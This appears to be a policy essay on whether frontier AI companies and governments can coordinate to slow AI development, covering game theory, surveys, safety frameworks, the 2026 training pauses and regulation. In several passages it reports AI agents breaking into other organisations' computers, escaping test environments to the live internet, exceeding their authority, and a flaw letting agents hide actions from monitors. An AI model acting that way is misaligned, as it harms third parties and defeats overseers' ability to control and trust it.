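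Neither proposal would halt development. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals, and the other two would still apply if every competitor agreed to stop. So by his own account, he may face a collective action problem over how fast to build AI, but not over whether to stop. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show more about whether he sees stopping as a collective action problem than another description of the risks would.

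### What researchers and the public say

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate than the current one, 27 per cent the current rate and 38 per cent a faster one. Because the question concerned global progress, respondents could choose a slower rate without worrying that a rival would pull ahead, but slightly more still chose a faster one. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, so some researchers evidently take the danger seriously without wanting everyone to slow down.

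The public is more cautious, although the answers vary with the question. After the 2023 letter, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults and estimated that 51 per cent would support a pause and 25 per cent would oppose it. The polling firm YouGov used other wordings and found 58 to 61 per cent support. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would wait with people who would ban the technology permanently, and the institute campaigns for a prohibition.

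Researchers and the public agree more closely about regulation than about speed. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts working in the United States. Asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts said not far enough. But a person can want stricter rules on privacy or fraud without wanting slower progress. All these surveys predate the Hugging Face attack, so they cannot show whether it changed anybody's mind.

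### Who gains from being regulated

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that their two companies are the frontier and need nobody's permission. He said that if they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he would regard that as attempted regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves.

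Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how regulation could favour large AI companies, since an audit costs about the same whatever the company's size. If an audit cost $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that such burdens will put new companies out of business before they can compete.

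This danger is real, but Sacks's remedy assumes away the problem it is supposed to solve, since a company that slows down alone might lose customers to the other. He also tells the companies to agree not to build superintelligence while warning them against forming a cartel.

A company that would profit from a rule it requests isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, either. In the first game above, a fine for being fast raises both companies' payoffs from 1 to 3, so a purely selfish company would ask the government to fine it, provided the fine applied to its rival too. The same company might also want rules that keep newcomers out.

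The terms of a law are more revealing. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, so they would apply to a start-up trying to reach the frontier but could spare one building smaller models, depending on where Congress drew the line. Townhall complained in September that Amodei had said nothing about product liability, which grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more than a small competitor. In November he wrote, in a passage thezvi quotes, that regulation should add to liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued, which answers the complaint on paper.

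In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI points out that the only federal AI safety bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports it.

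### Too much, and not nearly enough

Some critics oppose slowing AI progress, whoever proposes it. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, and that GPT-2 now looks primitive. The example shows that developers can overestimate a danger, but it is weak evidence about systems that have since broken into other companies' computers. According to InfoCom, President Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. A government that values its lead this highly may prefer racing over mutual restraint, even with better verification.

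Others think the proposals would leave the race largely unchanged. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna called in September for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's pace. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do later. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval.

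In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the danger worse but asks why the company winning the race should design the rules. His objection holds even if Amodei is entirely sincere, because the public is not represented in a negotiation between developers.

### Why statements cannot settle the question

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender can send it without giving anything up. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that intends to go fast gains if its rival believes it will be careful, so it has an incentive to promise care. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that the same is true in games like the assurance game described earlier. Even a company that has decided to race does better in that game if its rival is careful, so it still wants to persuade its rival to be cautious.

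Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about wanting restraint. If 95 per cent of sincere companies and 90 per cent of insincere ones would publish an essay calling for it, the essay raises the observer's estimate of the chance that the company is sincere from 50 to only 51 per cent. If 60 per cent of sincere companies but only 20 per cent of insincere ones would accept a costly delay, seeing only the delay would raise the estimate to 75 per cent.

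Amodei's November essay, published two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, came with a delay of at least six weeks to the training of the company's next model. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day the essay was published. But they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to hurt profits.

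A company can make its statements more informative by committing to something it would regret if they were false. It could publicly back the text of a particular bill, as Bullock proposes, or sign a contract to slow down once named rivals do the same and outside inspectors confirm it. A company in an assurance game should welcome that contract. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might sign too, but only if the penalty for breaking the contract exceeded the gain from racing ahead. A company that preferred the race would find reasons to refuse.

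## What AI companies have done under competition

No frontier developer is known to have signed such a contract. But most made public safety promises in 2023 and 2024, and several delayed work on their best models in 2026. A delay is better evidence of a company's willingness to show restraint than an essay is, because delaying puts the company at a disadvantage.

### How well they kept their promises

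Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined over the following year. The commitments included outside testing of their models and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies against a rubric based on the commitments, using what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on it, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

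A company may score zero in this study because it keeps its security arrangements private, and the risk of theft is a good reason to do so. The scores measure how much outsiders can confirm, which may differ a lot from how secure the weights are. But precautions that a rival cannot see give it little reason to trust the company.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8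 to 35 per cent. Most of the companies did not say which capabilities would make them pause development. They could fairly object that other industries have decades of accident data and they do not, but naming those capabilities requires no such data. Without that information, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had broken its promise to stop, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments.

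Companies have also released some models without first publishing safety reports. Goldman and Kahn (2025) note in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Competition is a plausible cause of such lapses, since writing a report takes time when a company is rushing to release a model, but neglect is also plausible.

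### Promises that depend on a rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

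The reasoning seems to be that withholding a second dangerous model achieves less once the first is on sale. Withholding it still helps, because each additional model gives an attacker another chance. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards on one model, and can try three equally weak models independently, the chance of succeeding at least once rises to 27 per cent. OpenAI's test of overall risk should detect this increase, but OpenAI applies the test itself.

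Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were carved in stone. That goes a little too far, since OpenAI promised to announce any lowering of its standards, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned to lower them quietly. The stronger worry is that if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful company would set the standard for the whole industry, and the others would only have to stay slightly above it.

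Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped a commitment to pause. Under the original policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 relies instead on published risk reports, outside reviewers and a safety roadmap, with a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, as does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. According to a reader's comment that quotes the appendix, posted on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a forum post about an imaginary pause, Anthropic must delay "as needed" while it has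 a lead, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until the lead is gone.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The author concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that this was Anthropic's fault. In reply, one reader quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said that developers would delay "if needed" and made no exception for cases where rivals did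 not delay. The reader thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless others don't delay".

Both sides have a point. Anthropic could rewrite its old promise, so the promise did not bind it much, and the company gave up less than the headlines suggested. But breaking the promise would have embarrassed the company, and rivals and employees could count on that embarrassment to discourage it. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment to abandon a model whose risks a company cannot contain, because that commitment made no exception for competition.

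The new rule ties the length of a delay to the company's lead. A company two months ahead must delay by at most two months, and a company level with its rival need not delay at all. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* is in much the same position when all the teams can see each other's progress. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The rule gives a follower some reason to hold back, because doing so lengthens the lead and therefore the delay required of the leader. But the follower would have to trust the leader to use the extra time for safety.

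### The slowdowns of 2026

Most of the delays in the table below affected one of two stages of training. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. During RL, agents that use software tools can do real damage if they escape their test environment.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Trigger | Scope | Length | Reported cost |
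|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI pauses RL training | Its agents attacked Hugging Face; Astra, a new model, showed signs of "Critical" hacking ability | Latest models meant for release; smaller runs continued | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays" |
| August | Anthropic pauses some training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests | Higher-risk RL environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | None published |
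| By mid-September | Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | One release | Not stated | None published |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and use with tools | 11 days | "A real competitive cost" |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authority | An October release | Successor released 17 November | None published |
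| November | Anthropic delays its next pre-training run | No incident, by its own account | Next frontier model; smaller projects continue | At least six weeks, to January | Over 100 more staff moved to safety work |
| From 30 November | Anthropic adds a waiting period | Concern about AI that speeds up its own development | Use of new frontier models in capability research | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Not known |

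The details of OpenAI's first pause come from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) confirms that the largest planned runs were still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days later. Anthropic described its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay in September and suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

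OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, but its new monitoring system may slow the company more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If such work took up half of the company's computing power, monitoring would use another 10 per cent of the total, equivalent to about 36 days of computing every year. A permanent demand on computing power matters more to a race than a short pause does, and it is easier to cut back once public attention moves on.

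The company rarely reveals enough for outsiders to check these claims. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October. If two companies had agreed to pause together, a 22-day delay in disclosure would have allowed the kind of hidden progress that makes pacing fail in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

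Independent evaluators had found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's account of its own September tests, however, was fairly credible because it was unflattering. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI's test agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet, and before resuming training, the company repaired the weaknesses they had used.

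### What rivals did meanwhile

Within nine hours on 12 September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei "points towards the right path forward." The products the companies released afterward show little sign of an agreement.

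Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) describes the two and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost less and overtook it on a general index compiled by the research firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. At that point Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index, the new Astra 62 and Carbon 60, while the old Astra would have scored about 57. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced prices 20 per cent lower than the previous Astra's but still twice Carbon's.

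Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reports that this mid-priced model beat comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models in most of the tests Google listed. Google is not known to have announced any delay after its leaders endorsed pacing, and neither is xAI, despite Elon Musk's comment that "Dario is right", nor any leading Chinese developer. In September Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China seemed to be having similar second thoughts. But a company can slow down without announcing it, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that these developers continued at full speed.

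New releases do not prove a race either, because a model that goes on sale in November has usually been in training for months, and a company could sell it while slowing work on its successor. Price cuts may have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI twice stopped training its best models and no rival publicly held back in response, which is more telling. OpenAI fell behind on the index during this period, which is the clearest outside sign of the "real competitive cost" it complained of, although the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra probably also contributed to the decline.

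Rivals may have had reason not to respond, since OpenAI had stopped to repair its own systems and had not asked them to match its pauses. A competitor whose models had not escaped might reasonably have concluded that the problem was OpenAI's.

### Forced to stop, or choosing to

Altman said the July attack forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers faces lawsuits, lost customers and the chance of a repeat, so it would have good reason to stop and fix the problem even if it had no competitors. OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic's in August, are therefore weak evidence about whether companies would hold back for the sake of mutual restraint.

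These pauses count against the bleakest view of the race. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma* describes a consensus that no company can slow down alone without falling behind, yet OpenAI stopped alone twice and was still among the leaders in November. The pauses also fit poorly with Marcus's claim that only competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions. But they lasted only days or weeks, so they don't show that a company could survive stopping for a year.

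The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI had planned an October release, so its customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship model. An agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but business customers would not want it either, so a careful company with no interest in pacing might have accepted the same delay.

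Anthropic's six-week delay is the strongest candidate for voluntary restraint. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where leads last only months. Anthropic used the time to tighten security and reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards.

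Even so, the delay was not really an offer to rivals, because Anthropic set no terms that depended on what OpenAI or Google did. It said it would wait longer if its own safety work was not finished by January. Amodei presented the company's recent steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants written into law. Anthropic was also leading the Artificial Analysis index at the time, so a delay was easier for it than for a company in third place, which is consistent with its own rule about leads.

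The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. It is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and Reuters links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic may extend the wait. Business Standard points out that the wait applies only to Anthropic. A rival that immediately used each new model to develop the next would gain two weeks on Anthropic with every generation.

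Both steps became public on 30 November, so early December is too soon to expect a response. If a rival delayed a major run in the following months without having had an incident of its own, that would be the first good evidence of reciprocity. Altman has at least said that companies need not wait for a law, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Amodei argues that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead China, which would limit any such response. Mathur puts that lead at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay by every American developer would use up 12 to 23 per cent of it.

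### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can improve the whole industry by example. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it uses "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices. His main example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

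In the first game described above, each company prefers to be fast whatever the other does. Suppose that a careful company lures staff worth h away from a fast rival. The careful company then gets h, and the fast one gets 5 − h. If both are careful, no staff move and each company still gets 3.

| Value of the staff (h) | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both are fast |
| Between 1 and 2 | One is careful and the other is fast |
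| Above 2 | Both are careful |

If h is 1.5, the careful company gets 1.5 and would get only 1 by speeding up. The fast company gets 3.5 and would get only 3 by being careful, so neither gains by changing. Pressure from recruits can therefore support one company with a reputation for care without making its rivals careful, and that company could sincerely report that its principles help it to hire. Amodei's account would fit either this middle case or a real race to the top. The difference is whether rivals adopt the burdensome practices as well as the easy ones.

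Some practices did spread between companies. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google followed with their own frameworks within nine months, and the Seoul commitments made such frameworks an industry expectation. In September 2026 OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI has since begun a practice of its own, writing a "safety case" (an explicit argument that a planned training run is safe) before major RL runs, and Altman hopes other companies will build on the idea.

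Companies have a much worse record of keeping practices that could stop them from selling a product. OpenAI once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but since April 2025 it has been willing to release "high" risk models with safeguards. According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, the company also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause at a time when no major rival had yet made an equally firm one.

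Stelling and colleagues' scores give a rough measure of how much companies have copied each other. They calculated that a company could score 52 per cent just by adopting the best practices found across existing frameworks. The highest actual score was 35 per cent, so even the top company had not adopted many of its competitors' good ideas. The scores date from 2025 and the frameworks have changed since, but a strong race to the top should have closed more of the gap by then.

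Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. thezvi concludes that Anthropic draws others into a race towards safety and a race towards superintelligence, and considers this a bad trade because even the best current safety practices are inadequate. The net effect is unknown because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it has not.

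Embedded evaluators are probably the best example of a burdensome practice that a rival copied. Anthropic began working with them in October, and its evaluator has published findings that outsiders could not have produced. One was that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each wants to protect its intellectual property.

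## What governments have done to restrain AI

A company can dismiss its evaluators or shorten its waiting period at any time, so Amodei wants Congress to make such practices compulsory for all companies. The European Union and three American states have already passed binding laws on the most capable models, but these mostly require developers to assess risks, write plans and report accidents. No government is known to have limited how fast a company may improve its models.

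### Europe, the states and a one-page accord

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most power. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had duties under it since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on the model and order the company to withdraw it from the European market.

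Most large developers have also signed a code of practice on how to comply. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, describes the code as highly contested, non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. But the underlying legal duties apply to a company whether or not it has signed.

Europe has relaxed other parts of the law. Duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those duties mainly concern unfair or faulty decisions, so the delay has little direct effect on the risk of catastrophe.

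California's frontier safety law, in force since January 2026, covers companies with revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Each must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's law is similar but takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law.

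California lets each company write the plan it must follow. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is what the administration calls AI. The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes problems. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month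 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who checks | Largest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue (or €15 million if higher), and withdrawal of the model | Enforceable since August |
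| California law | Large frontier developers | State emergency office and attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York law | Much the same companies | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Auditors the companies hire | None | First deadline on 31 December |

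Penalties differ greatly. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year could owe the EU $1.5 billion, but it earns enough to cover California's maximum fine for one violation in about ten minutes. If breaking a rule were worth $20 million to the company, California's fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if it thought the chance of paying was more than about 1.3 per cent. However, regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a company may care more about the publicity than about the fine.

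The accord resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, but with outside auditors from the start. Trump called it "morally binding". It could still gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can sue companies that deceive the public. The FTC is already investigating several AI developers, and a company that advertised controls it did not have might be easy to sue.

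It is too early to tell how well any of these rules work. The Commission has had its powers for four months, and New York's law has not taken effect. After the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, the first large fine against a technology company took eight months, and the first above €1 billion took five years. A lack of heavy fines by December 2026 would therefore not show that the AI Act is ineffective, and companies' cooperation so far would not show that it can stop a dangerous model.

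### Congress and the states

Congress had passed no law restraining frontier developers by early December. In Congress's clearest vote on AI regulation, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Industry groups want a single national rule instead of separate state laws, and one of them counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

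Trump then put pressure on the states himself. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on frontier models. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

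The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding their own duties in these areas. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that her version also adds audits for AI that helps build new models, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

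A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closer to what Amodei asked for. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as drafted might not have covered the attack that prompted it.

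Both bills were still in committee. Lieu wants his passed before the current Congress ends, but the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, will probably do most of the work. Members of Congress also compete over jurisdiction. Obernolte and Trahan split an earlier draft into 11 bills because as many as eight committees had a claim on it. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

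### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Companies could also try to agree on a slower pace without waiting for a law, but such an agreement might violate antitrust law. Since 1890, American law has forbidden agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two carmakers agreed to delay their new models by six months, both would save money, customers would have less choice, and prosecutors would call it a cartel. A good motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A contract committing each AI company to slow down once its rivals do, the most informative signal of sincerity described earlier, would raise the same problem.

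An analysis published by Mondaq, a legal commentary site, distinguishes two kinds of cooperation between companies. In the first, companies tell each other about flaws in their models, attempted misuse, accidents and defences. Federal agencies said in 2014 that sharing similar technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. In the second, companies discuss what their models can do, how much they are investing in training, when they will release a model or how fast the industry should move. These discussions are much closer to fixing output, although a company may always slow down on its own.

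The dividing line is not always clear, since a company that warns its rivals about a model's new hacking ability also reveals how capable the model is. But antitrust law may push companies towards the safer kind of disclosure described earlier, which confirms that everyone is keeping a promise without revealing who is ahead.

Officials see no need for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for work on safety and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post before him, argued that companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products.

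Kanter's argument holds for a faulty product, which a company can fix alone, but not for a danger that comes from the race itself, because a company that slows down alone may lose. The companies therefore want clearer permission, but the officials have mostly offered reassurance about sharing information rather than agreeing on pace. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and it can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. But neither the guidance nor an advance answer would bind a court, and private plaintiffs, who can win three times their losses, could still sue.

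In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but still favour structured talks on safety. Government supervision could keep prices and customers off the agenda, but it would not by itself make an agreement on release dates legal. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a rule. Antitrust law therefore restricts private agreements on pace much more than it restricts the legislation Amodei is asking for.

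### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange was to take place by November.

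Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the meeting would advance their dialogue. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi had urged cooperation to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).

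The two governments are not known to have held a separate session of the dialogue by early December. The summit may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately. Nobody has published shared testing methods or a procedure for the incident channel.

The Shenzhen understanding extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise requires leaders to give up much, since few want to hand such decisions to a machine. An army could also comply with the Shenzhen understanding by having an officer approve whatever the software recommends.

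The incident channel could be more useful. If an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a prompt warning might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But each government would first have to know what its own companies' systems had done. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would need to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no such general federal rule, and California's 15-day reporting deadline would be much too slow for a hotline.

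Even a perfect channel would not restrain development, because it would carry information about accidents but not about whether the other side is holding back. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest September agreement may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree to, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

### Keeping chips from a negotiating partner

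The American government has used binding rules with heavy penalties mainly to slow China. Export controls keep the best AI chips from Chinese buyers, though the policy has wavered. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its second-tier H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

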